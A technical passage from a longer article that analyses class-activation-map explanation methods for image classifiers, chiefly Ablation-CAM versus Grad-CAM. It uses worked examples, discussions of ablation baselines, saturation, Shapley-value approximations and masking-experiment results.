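2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
3. Multiply the image by the rescaled map, which keeps the pixels where the map is strongly active and dims the rest.
4. Run the whole network on the masked image, take the output for the class and subtract the output for a baseline image.
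5. Pass the results for all the maps through a softmax, so that the weights are positive and add up to one.
6. Add up the original maps with these weights, apply a ReLU and enlarge the result.

Score-CAM is structured much like RISE, which also adds up masks weighted by the network's output. RISE draws its masks at random, while Score-CAM uses only one mask for each feature map.

Because step 5 applies a softmax, subtracting the same baseline output from every result doesn't change the weights, but the spread of the weights depends heavily on the kind of output. If two masked images have class scores of 8 and 5, the first map's weight is $e^3$ (about 20) times the second's. If the outputs are confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is $e^{0.8}$ (about 2.2). The published algorithm specifies the class score, but the paper's notation defines the output as a probability, so a replication should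 state which one it uses.

*FD-CAM* (2022), which combines score-based and gradient-based weights, describes perturbation methods as changing either the input or the model. Score-CAM changes the input, keeping only the region where a map is active, and measures how much of the output remains. Ablation-CAM changes the model, removing only the map, and measures how much of the output is lost.

Suppose the score for "dog" is 10 when the network detects both a face and fur, and 0 when either is missing. Removing either map lowers the score by 10, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of 1, but keeping only the face or only the fur gives a score of 0. If either one were enough for a score of 10, each region would score 10 alone, and removing either map would leave the score unchanged because the other would be sufficient. With only these two maps, Score-CAM's softmax would give each a weight of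 0.5 in both situations, because it depends only on the difference between their scores.

Score-CAM also doesn't isolate a pattern the way ablation does. A mask from the face map keeps every pixel in the bright region, including any fur, collar or background there. A high score shows that the region contains enough evidence for the class, but another map may have detected that evidence.

### What stands for absence

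Each method has to replace what it removes with some value, because a network has no input that means "nothing here". The network processes that value like any other, so the output may fall because the evidence is gone or because the replacement is misleading.

A grey square has sharp edges and a flat colour that few photographs contain. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might label an oval piece of an image on a plain background "balloon" because of its outline. Blurring avoids the hard edges but can remove too little, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used blur when adding pixels to an empty image and a constant colour when removing them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes filling the square with random pixel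 values instead, which removes the flat colour but adds noise.

Even a pixel value of zero is ambiguous, because image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from the image. Zero means that average colour if the masking happens after the subtraction, and black if it happens before.

A patch filled with content from another image looks more natural in itself but may not match its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues compared patches taken from the same position in other images with patches generated from the neighbouring pixels. The generated patches gave heatmaps that concentrated more on the object. They also changed the meaning of importance, because a patch that can be predicted well from its neighbours is replaced with nearly the same content and so appears unimportant. A pixel in the middle of a uniformly coloured saxophone may get a low importance score even if the network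 uses it.

The same problem arises with feature maps. Morcos and colleagues compared setting maps to zero with setting each cell to its average over many images. In their CIFAR-10 networks, zeros did significantly less damage, even though an average seems more neutral. This is probably because many cells are exactly zero for any given image after a ReLU, while the average is a faint activation spread over the whole map, which perhaps no single image produces. The result supports Ablation-CAM's use of zero, at least for maps taken after a ReLU.

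Zero did much worse in a language model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input, which is what an ablation should measure. "Spoofing" is the effect of false information that the replacement adds. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

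$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output for input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. No constant contains information about the particular input, so any extra damage from using another constant must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences in which the model had to supply the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant caused only 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as values taken from other inputs. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore spoofing. These components were attention heads and blocks whose outputs can be negative, so zero does not specifically mean "pattern absent". The percentages may not carry over to an image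 network, but they are a reason for caution when ablating a vision transformer. Using optimal constants in Ablation-CAM would require a search for each of the 512 or 2,048 maps before explaining the first image.

A sensible value for one map still doesn't guarantee a sensible combination of maps. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first value from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. Both values are normal, but the combined point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that with enough replacements this happens for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

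Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that real images leave inactive. In VGG-16's fully connected layers, one unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ from the strengths of two feature maps. If the second is at least as strong as the first in every real image, the unit always outputs zero. If $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = 4$, and the unit's output is multiplied by −2 in the class score, ablating the second map raises the unit's output from 0 to 3 and lowers the score by 6. Ablation-CAM would count those 6 points as evidence from the second map, although the unit contributes nothing to any real prediction.

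Researchers have proposed several remedies, mostly for language models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways of detecting harmful interventions, lists using replacement values from other inputs, using optimal constants, and using a diffusion model to move altered activations back towards normal ones. Wang and Lu take replacement values from a matched image without the cue. These values fit the context well, but the method requires an edited copy of every image.

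Another option is to keep the intervention and check how unusual the resulting activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, measures how far altered activations lie from normal ones in units of their usual variation, and flags distances above 2. That threshold would not suit Ablation-CAM directly, because if 512 values follow a normal distribution, those of an ordinary image already lie about $\sqrt{512}$, or 23, units from the average.

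Ablating one of ResNet-50's last feature maps cannot activate an inactive unit, because the head contains no ReLUs. Zeroing a map removes its term from the sum that gives the class score and leaves the other terms unchanged. The baseline still matters. If the map were replaced with its average over many images instead of zeros, the drop would measure only how much the map's mean activation in this image differs from its usual level.

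## What mathematical analysis shows about ablation weights and gradient weights

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM disagree even when the network is not saturated, because their weights are different kinds of quantity. A Grad-CAM weight is an average slope, while a score drop is an amount, measured in points of the class score. The usual argument for ablation weights, that gradients fail when a network saturates, is partly true but does not explain this difference.

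### Slopes and contributions

A first-order approximation connects the two. Setting a cell to zero lowers its activation by $A^k_{ij}$. If the head is close to linear over that distance, the class score falls by the derivative times $A^k_{ij}$. Adding up the cells of the map gives

$$y_c - y_c^k \approx \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that multiplying the gradient by a network's input approximates the effect of replacing that input with zero. Grad-CAM computes its weights by averaging the derivatives without this multiplication.

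With global average pooling and a linear layer, the approximation is exact. Write $u_k$ for the learned weight of map $k$, as before, and $m_k$ for the map's mean. The map adds $u_k m_k$ points to the class score, so its score drop is $u_k m_k$. Its Grad-CAM weight is $u_k/Z$, however active the map is. Suppose there are two maps, with learned weights of 2 and 1, means of 1 and 4, and no constant term, so the class score is 6. The rest of the table is a derivation from the definitions:

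| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight $u_k$ | 2 | 1 |
| Mean activation $m_k$ | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM weight | $2/Z$ | $1/Z$ |
| Score drop | 2 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM weight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Score drop divided by the map's sum | $2/Z$ | $1/Z$ |

Grad-CAM gives map 1 twice the weight of map 2, and Ablation-CAM reverses that ratio. The last row divides each drop by the sum of the map's activations, $Zm_k$, and recovers the CAM weights. The published formula instead divides every drop by the class score, so activation affects the heatmap twice, first through the drop and again when the weight multiplies the map. As a result, map 2 contributes eight times as much as map 1 to the Ablation-CAM heatmap, although it adds only twice as many points to the class score.

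To see the effect, let the maps have four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the learned weights, the heatmap is 12 in the top left cell and 4 in each of the others. These values average 6, the class score, so the top left cell accounts for 3 points and each of the others for 1. With the Ablation-CAM weights, the top left cell is 4 and the others are 2.67. After rescaling, the three weaker cells have a brightness of 0.67 instead of 0.33. The broad, strongly active map reduces the contrast, although its learned weight is the smaller one.

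Fu and colleagues prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM give the same heatmap for the last convolutional layer of networks with this kind of head. Their proof uses a version of Ablation-CAM that divides each drop in class score by the sum of the removed feature map's values. This result does not hold for the published formula, as the example shows.

In VGG-16 the derivatives also vary from cell to cell, which creates a different problem for Grad-CAM. Suppose a map has two cells with activations of 4 and 0 and derivatives of 1 and −1. The derivatives average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight. But if the head is linear over this range, ablation measures a 4-point drop in the class score, all of it from the active cell. Grad-CAM's average counts both cells equally, even though removing the map doesn't change the inactive one.

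### Saturation and redundancy inside the head

Saturation is a separate reason for the weights to differ. It makes the first-order approximation itself fail. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the strengths of two feature maps, and let the class score be

$$y = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

One ReLU is enough to build this function, because it equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$. If $a_1 = 1.5$ and $a_2 = 0.2$, the score is 1 and a small change to either map leaves it there, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM would give neither map any weight. Removing the first map lowers the score to 0.2, a drop of 0.8, while removing the second changes nothing, so ablation identifies the first map as the more important one.

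A gradient can understate an input's effect even when the function bends gradually. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, gives an example equivalent to $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the input is 1. The function is nearly flat around $x = 1$, so any method that uses only its behavior near that point has the same problem.

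Gradients can also overstate a feature's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, its output and gradient are both zero. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient has jumped to 1, and the gradient times the input has jumped to 10.1. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.1. A score drop cannot jump this way because it is the difference between two class scores that each change continuously with the activations.

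Ablation can also miss important maps. In the earlier example, $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, either map is enough for the full score when both equal 1, so removing one leaves the score at 1. Both drops are zero, as are both gradients, and Ablation-CAM produces a blank heatmap even though the score depends entirely on these two maps. Shrikumar and colleagues use this example to show that perturbation methods and gradient methods both fail under saturation.

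This contradicts the common claim that Ablation-CAM avoids saturation. Jung and Oh (2021), for instance, describe Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM as "free from the saturation issue" in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. Ablation-CAM avoids saturation only when removing a single map brings the head out of the flat region. If the remaining maps keep it there, the drop is zero. Such redundancy is plausible in a trained classifier, since Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalize well tend to depend little on any single map.

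Grad-CAM has trouble with saturation because it takes the gradient at a single point, so the example doesn't count against gradients in general. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient while scaling all the activations up from zero to their actual values. With both maps at 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second, so each map contributes 0.5. With activations of 1.5 and 0.2, the contributions are 0.88 and 0.12. Using derivatives along a path would therefore solve both examples, while ablating one map at a time solves only the one with activations of 1.5 and 0.2.

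### The sigmoid illustration

Desai and Ramaswamy illustrate the problem with a network whose output passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. When the output is close to 1, the curve is nearly flat and the gradient nearly zero. This is real saturation, but it is in the wrong place to harm a Grad-CAM heatmap. A short derivation shows why. If $p = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$, the chain rule gives

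$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every cell of every map. At $y = 10$, it shrinks all the Grad-CAM weights to about 0.0045% of their former size. Dividing the heatmap by its largest value cancels the factor, so the heatmap looks the same as it did before the sigmoid.

The exception comes from limited numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 18 rounds to exactly 1, so software that calculates $p(1-p)$ gets zero and the heatmap is blank. Even when $p$ does not round to 1, weights too small for the number format may underflow to zero. Taking the gradient before the sigmoid, as Grad-CAM normally does, avoids this.

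The sigmoid distorts ablation weights more than gradient weights. Like softmax in the worked example, it magnifies the ratio between a large score drop and a small one, but it leaves the ratio between gradient weights unchanged.

Softmax gradients differ from sigmoid gradients because softmax makes each class's confidence depend on all the scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour gradients of the confidence, partly because an activation can raise every class score equally without changing any confidence, which is the problem Oh and Noh address. They make an exception for Grad-CAM and similar methods because gradients of the confidence tend to vanish near saturation.

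Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out what this does to the heatmap. Let $E_j$ be the Grad-CAM heatmap for class $j$, computed from its class score and without the final ReLU. The heatmap computed from the confidence in class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(E_c - E_j)$$

The gradient of the network's confidence in a class contrasts that class with its rivals, in proportion to the probability the network assigns to each rival. In one photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog when computed from the class score, but not when computed from the confidence.

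As the network becomes more certain, every $p_j$ in the sum shrinks. Cai says the heatmap then fades to nothing, and shows a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as "axolotl" with a confidence above $1 - 10^{-15}$, for which the confidence-based heatmap missed the animal. The fading alone is again harmless, because rescaling restores the brightness and leaves a contrast with the strongest rivals. The heatmap fails because 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a confidence to 1. Cai instead takes the gradient of $y_c + \ln p_c$, which keeps the contrast and adds a term that does not vanish.

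### XGrad-CAM's two axioms

Fu and colleagues approached the choice of weights from the other end. They wrote down two properties that a heatmap should have and looked for weights that satisfy them. Sensitivity requires each map's total contribution to the heatmap to equal its score drop:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_k A^k_{ij} = y_c - y_c^k$$

Conservation requires the whole heatmap, before the ReLU, to add up to the class score:

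$$\sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_k A^k_{ij} = y_c$$

Both axioms can hold only if the score drops add up to the class score. The two totals often differ, and then no choice of weights satisfies both axioms. For example, if two maps are redundant and the class score is 1, removing either map alone leaves the score at 1, so the drops add up to 0. A constant term in the final layer also causes a mismatch, even when the head is linear.

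The method they derived, XGrad-CAM, therefore aims to satisfy the axioms as closely as possible. Its starting point is a property of networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so near that image the head is a linear function plus a constant. The class score is then the sum of gradient times activation over all cells, plus a remainder that comes from the bias terms in the later layers. Fu and colleagues measured this remainder on 1,000 images in five networks, along with the error in approximating each score drop by gradient times activation. Both were small on average in the last layers, so they left them out, and the weights follow directly:

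$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i',j'} A^k_{i'j'}}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This is still an average slope, but each cell counts in proportion to its activation. In the two-cell example above, with activations of 4 and 0 and derivatives of 1 and −1, the XGrad-CAM weight is 1. Multiplying the map by this weight and adding up the cells gives 4, the number of points the map contributes. With global average pooling, all the derivatives in a map are equal, so XGrad-CAM reduces to Grad-CAM.

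The published Ablation-CAM weight satisfies neither axiom in general. Map $k$'s total in the heatmap is its score drop multiplied by the map's sum and divided by the class score $y_c$, so it equals the drop only if the sum equals $y_c$ or the drop is zero. In the four-cell example, the maps' sums are 4 and 16 and the class score is 6. The maps' totals are therefore 1.33 and 10.67 instead of the score drops, 2 and 4, and the heatmap adds up to 12 instead of 6. Multiplying all the weights by a constant could correct the heatmap's total, but not each map's share of it.

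Fu and colleagues report how far several methods depart from the axioms on the ImageNet validation images, using the last spatial layer of VGG-16. They give the conservation error as a fraction of the class score and the sensitivity error in class score points per map.

| Method | Conservation error | Sensitivity error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.303 | 0.030 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |
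| Ablation-CAM, with each drop divided by the map's sum | 0.145 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.008 |

Ablation-CAM's zero error follows by construction and applies to the modified formula. Grad-CAM++ does badly partly because the errors depend on the overall size of the weights, even though that size doesn't affect a rescaled heatmap.

The table also indicates how nonlinear the head of VGG-16 is in practice. In the modified version of Ablation-CAM, the heatmap sums to the total of all the score drops, so a conservation error of 0.145 means that this total typically differs from the class score by about 15%. Redundancy as complete as in the toy example would give an error of 1. Some redundancy may still be present but offset by other maps that are effective only in combination, because their drops overstate their contributions.

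For XGrad-CAM, each map's total is exactly its gradient times its activation, so the sensitivity error of 0.008 is the average gap between that product and the true score drop. If a class score of 20 came equally from 512 maps, each map would contribute 0.039 points, so the gap is modest but not negligible. Grad-CAM uses the same derivatives at the same point, but its error is almost four times as large. Most of Grad-CAM's departure from the score drops in VGG-16 therefore seems to come from averaging over cells regardless of their activation, and less from saturation.

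### Score drops as approximate Shapley values

Redundancy is a familiar problem in cooperative game theory, where the task is to divide a payoff among players whose contributions overlap. The Shapley value solves it by averaging a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. In the setting proposed by Jung and Oh, the players are feature maps, the payoff is the class score, and an absent map has zero in every cell. If $y(S)$ is the class score with only the maps in set $S$ present, the Shapley value of map $k$ among $K$ maps is

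$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big(y(S \cup \{k\}) - y(S)\big)$$

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, list the four properties that together uniquely determine this formula. Interchangeable players receive equal credit. A player who never changes the payoff, known as a dummy, receives none. The credits add up to the full payoff minus the payoff with no players. If a game's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of two other games, each player's credit is the sum of that player's credits in those two games.

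If two maps are redundant, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Ablation-CAM measures only the case in which the map joins last. This case is the single term in the formula where $S$ contains all the other maps, and its coefficient is $1/K$, or 1/512 in VGG-16. Jung and Oh therefore treat the score drop as an approximation to the Shapley value.

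When the head is linear, the approximation is exact. Each map adds the same amount to the score whichever maps are already there, so every term in the average equals the score drop. In their supplement, Jung and Oh prove this for ResNet-50 and similar networks up to a constant factor, which is 1 because the coefficients in the formula add up to 1. Dividing by $y_c$, as Ablation-CAM does, changes only the scale as long as the score is positive.

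When the head is not linear, the error has a recognizable form. Cai expands the payoff to second order to obtain a closed formula for Shapley values, with locations in the image as the players. Applying the same algebra to whole maps gives the following derivation, where $H_{lk}$ contains the second derivatives of the class score with respect to pairs of cells in maps $l$ and $k$:

$$(y_c - y_c^k) - \phi_k \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l \neq k} (A^l)^{\top} H_{lk}\, A^k$$

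The score drop differs from the Shapley value by half the sum of the map's interactions with all the others. The drop is smaller than the Shapley value when two maps can replace each other, because their interaction is negative, and larger when they work only together, because it is positive. The formula is only a guide to VGG-16, whose class score is piecewise linear. The score's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but maps still interact when an ablation moves the score from one linear piece to another.

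### LIFT-CAM and the measured similarities

Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require the class score for every subset of 512 maps, or about $10^{154}$ scores. Jung and Oh approximate the values in two ways. One averages over randomly chosen orders of the maps. The other, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, and needs only one backward pass.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for the actual feature maps with those for a reference, which in LIFT-CAM is the set of all-zero maps. It then works backwards from the class score. At a linear layer it uses the learned weights, as an ordinary gradient does. At a ReLU it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output from the reference divided by the change in its input. This ratio can be nonzero even where the derivative is zero, so a contribution can pass through a saturated unit. LIFT-CAM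 adds up the contributions over a map's cells to get the map's weight.

These weights add up to the class score minus the score with every map absent, as Shapley values do. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of explanation methods, uses this property to place DeepLIFT among the methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions. The right total doesn't guarantee the right shares, however. Three small heads show the differences (all the values are derivations from the definitions):

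| Class score | $a_1, a_2$ | Gradients | Score drops | Shapley values | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ | 1.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\min(a_1, a_2)$ | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

In the last row both maps are necessary. Ablation gives them equal weights, which is correct up to scale, while DeepLIFT gives all the weight to the weaker map. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this failure of the rule that LIFT-CAM uses and propose a more elaborate rule to correct it. So ablation can do better than LIFT-CAM when both maps are necessary, although LIFT-CAM handles redundant maps better.

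Jung and Oh measured how closely each method's weights match the Shapley values on real images. They used VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object, and selected 500 random images from each. They estimated the reference Shapley values by averaging over 10,000 random orders of the feature maps, which took about five million runs of the head per image. Repeated estimates agreed almost perfectly, so the reference is reliable. They compared the weights by cosine similarity, which ignores scale and is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles.

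| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

Ablation-CAM comes close to the Shapley values, and LIFT-CAM comes slightly closer. The remaining gap probably arises because each score drop leaves out what the map would contribute with fewer other maps present. Jung and Oh attribute the gap to ablation weights not adding up to the right total, but that can't be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity does not depend on the total.

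The differences between datasets fit this explanation. Weights from a single random order had an average similarity between runs of 0.876 on ImageNet, but only 0.384 on VOC and 0.444 on COCO. In the VOC and COCO networks, a map's contribution therefore depends more on which other maps are already present, and Ablation-CAM matches the Shapley values less well.

Ablation also uses its 512 runs efficiently. With the same number of runs on ImageNet, KernelSHAP, a general method that estimates Shapley values by regression on random subsets, reached a similarity of only 0.708. It needed ten times as many to reach 0.994. The high similarities may be specific to the last convolutional layer, where little of the network remains to create interactions. LIFT-CAM's similarity fell from 0.980 to 0.924 one layer earlier and to 0.879 two layers earlier. Jung and Oh did not report Ablation-CAM's similarity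 at those earlier layers.

### Whether the similarities are fair to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM weights would differ from Shapley values even if Grad-CAM made no mistakes, because a Shapley value is a contribution and a Grad-CAM weight is a slope. The gap between 0.972 and 0.489 is therefore not decisive. In the earlier example with global average pooling, the Shapley values of the two maps are 2 and 4, and the Grad-CAM weights are in a ratio of 2:1. Their cosine similarity is only 0.8, even though the Grad-CAM heatmap divides the class score exactly among the cells.

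A fairer comparison would use each map's total in the heatmap, which is its weight times the sum of its activations. This multiplication turns a gradient weight, which is a slope, into a contribution. In the example, Grad-CAM's totals are in a ratio of 2:4 and match the Shapley values perfectly. Ablation-CAM's totals are in a ratio of 2:16, with a similarity of 0.94, because its weights already reflect the activations and the heatmap multiplies by them again. LIFT-CAM has the same problem because Jung and Oh model the class score as a sum over maps that are either present or absent, while the heatmap multiplies each weight by the map's actual activations.

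XGrad-CAM's score in the table is further evidence that the units matter. Multiplying each of its weights by the sum of the corresponding map gives gradient times activation, which Fu and colleagues found to be close to the true score drop. Yet its weights score 0.406 on ImageNet, lower than Grad-CAM's. This comparison may be unreliable, because the supplement gives Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM different masking scores on ResNet-50, where the two formulas produce identical heatmaps for the last convolutional layer. Either Jung and Oh took the maps from a different point in the network, or at least one implementation does not follow the published formula.

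Different units probably do not explain the whole gap. Grad-CAM has a larger sensitivity error than XGrad-CAM in VGG-16, so its totals would still be less accurate after the conversion. Jung and Oh compared only the raw weights, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

The answer also depends on whether the players should be maps or locations. Cai treats locations as players and shows that a location's Shapley value is, to first order, the sum over all maps of gradient times activation at that location. HiResCAM uses this formula, and Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap for classifiers with global average pooling. Hamilton and colleagues likewise find that Grad-CAM agrees with Shapley values for these classifiers, but that it can give credit to a dummy location when the derivatives vary across a map. This happens because Grad-CAM uses one weight per map, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues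 identify as a weakness of Ablation-CAM too.

For ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM's weights are exactly proportional to the Shapley values of the maps, and Grad-CAM's heatmap is exactly proportional to the Shapley values of the locations. The second result is closer to what a viewer wants to know, because a heatmap shows locations. However, Jung and Oh report that masking scores improved as they averaged over more orders, which supports using contributions as weights. The extra emphasis on active maps may therefore be useful in practice, even though the class score does not justify it.

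## Experiments that mask the image and measure the class score

Ablation-CAM measures how much each feature map contributes to the class score and uses this to infer which regions of the image matter. Masking experiments test that inference by keeping or covering the regions a heatmap marks as important, running the network again and comparing the class score with the score for the full image. In these tests, Ablation-CAM usually beats Grad-CAM on VGG-16 by a few percentage points. Its results are less consistent on other networks and against other methods.

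### The measures

A hard mask keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the brightest 20% of the heatmap, and blanks out the rest. A soft mask multiplies each pixel by the value at that point in a heatmap rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a pixel where the rescaled heatmap is 0.3 keeps 30% of its value.

Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in the class for image $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image. Over $N$ images, the average drop is

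$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\ Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

A smaller drop in confidence is better, because a good mask keeps the parts of the image the network relies on. If masking raises the confidence, the drop counts as zero. The rate of increase is the share of images where that happens, and higher is better. The win rate is the share of images on which one method has a smaller drop than another. All three measures can use class scores instead of confidences.

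Suppose two methods, A and B, explain the same four images:

| Image | Confidence, full image | With A's mask | With B's mask | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

The average drop is 18.75% for A and 15% for B. B wins on two images, A on one, and they tie on the fourth. But A has the higher rate of increase, 50% against 25%, so the measures can rank A and B differently.

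Insertion and deletion curves don't require a single cutoff. For insertion, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image, adds pixels in order from brightest to dimmest in the heatmap, and records the confidence at each step. Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order. The score is the area under each curve, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion. If an image has four equal parts and the confidence goes 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 as they are added, the insertion area is 0.6. If it goes 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 as they are removed, the deletion area is 0.2. Only the order of the pixels matters, so the heatmap's overall brightness has no effect.

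Suppose a picture shows two dogs and either is enough for full confidence. If the test keeps only the highlighted regions, a heatmap that covers one dog and a heatmap that covers both have an average drop of zero. Only removing those regions distinguishes the two heatmaps, because the confidence stays high until both dogs are gone. Jung and Oh therefore added a measure called average drop in deletion, which applies the inverted soft mask to dim the image where the heatmap is bright. A larger drop is better.

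### The 2020 experiment

Desai and Ramaswamy tested their method on ImageNet validation images with hard masks. They kept the top 20% of pixels for every method, so no heatmap could gain by covering more of the picture. Their supplement repeats the test with other networks and with larger masks. These are the average drops, in percent:

| Network | Pixels kept | Output measured | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
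|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | confidence | 41.52 | 45.15 | 61.33 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | class score | 29.23 | 34.07 | 47.47 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | confidence | 34.45 | 40.28 | 53.29 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | class score | 22.55 | 28.67 | 38.75 |
| AlexNet | 20% | confidence | 76.38 | 80.65 | 78.16 |
| AlexNet | 20% | class score | 58.48 | 66.07 | 61.75 |
| AlexNet | 50% | confidence | 76.62 | 80.42 | 79.36 |
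| ResNet-50 | 20% | confidence | 31.01 | 31.70 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | class score | 19.96 | 21.41 | not tested |

On VGG-16 and AlexNet, which both have fully connected layers, Ablation-CAM does better than Grad-CAM at every mask size. On VGG-16 with 30% of the pixels kept, Ablation-CAM had the smaller drop in confidence on 48.91% of images, compared with 32.79% for Grad-CAM. The remaining 18% are ties, probably images where both masks raised the confidence, so both drops counted as zero.

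On Inception-v3 the two methods had similar average drops, 23.91% and 24.24%, and Grad-CAM had the higher rate of increase in confidence. On ResNet-50 the rates of increase were also close, at 29.70% for Ablation-CAM and 29.93% for Grad-CAM. Both networks end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so the two methods derive their feature-map weights from the same learned parameters. The heatmaps still differ. Measured by class score on ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM did better on 46.78% of images and Grad-CAM on 36.05%, whereas identical heatmaps would have tied on every image.

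AlexNet's confidence dropped by about 76% whether 20% or 50% of the pixels were kept, although keeping more pixels should make the image easier to recognize. Desai and Ramaswamy link AlexNet's large drops to its poorer generalization. Alternatively, AlexNet may react mainly to the blank area and its edges, in which case most of the drop has little to do with the heatmap.

### Why Grad-CAM++ lost its lead

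Chattopadhyay and colleagues had reported that Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on the average drop metric. In the 2020 experiment, Grad-CAM++ did far worse than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the reversal to mask size. They say the two methods kept different numbers of pixels in the earlier comparison, and the one that kept more did better.

With soft masks, replacing each value in a rescaled heatmap with its square root will usually lower the average drop, even though the new heatmap contains no new information about the network. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.5, so the soft mask shows twice as much of that pixel. The order of the pixels stays the same, so a hard mask that keeps the top 20% doesn't change.

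Grad-CAM++ heatmaps are brighter than Grad-CAM heatmaps. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) measured the total brightness of each heatmap on a scale from 0 to 100 and called it complexity. On ResNet-50, complexity was 44.0 for Grad-CAM++ and 22.2 for Grad-CAM, and the average drops were 12.8% and 33.0%. One reason for the difference in brightness is that the Grad-CAM++ formula uses only positive derivatives, so a feature map that counts against the class gets a weight of zero, while Grad-CAM gives it a negative weight and subtracts it.

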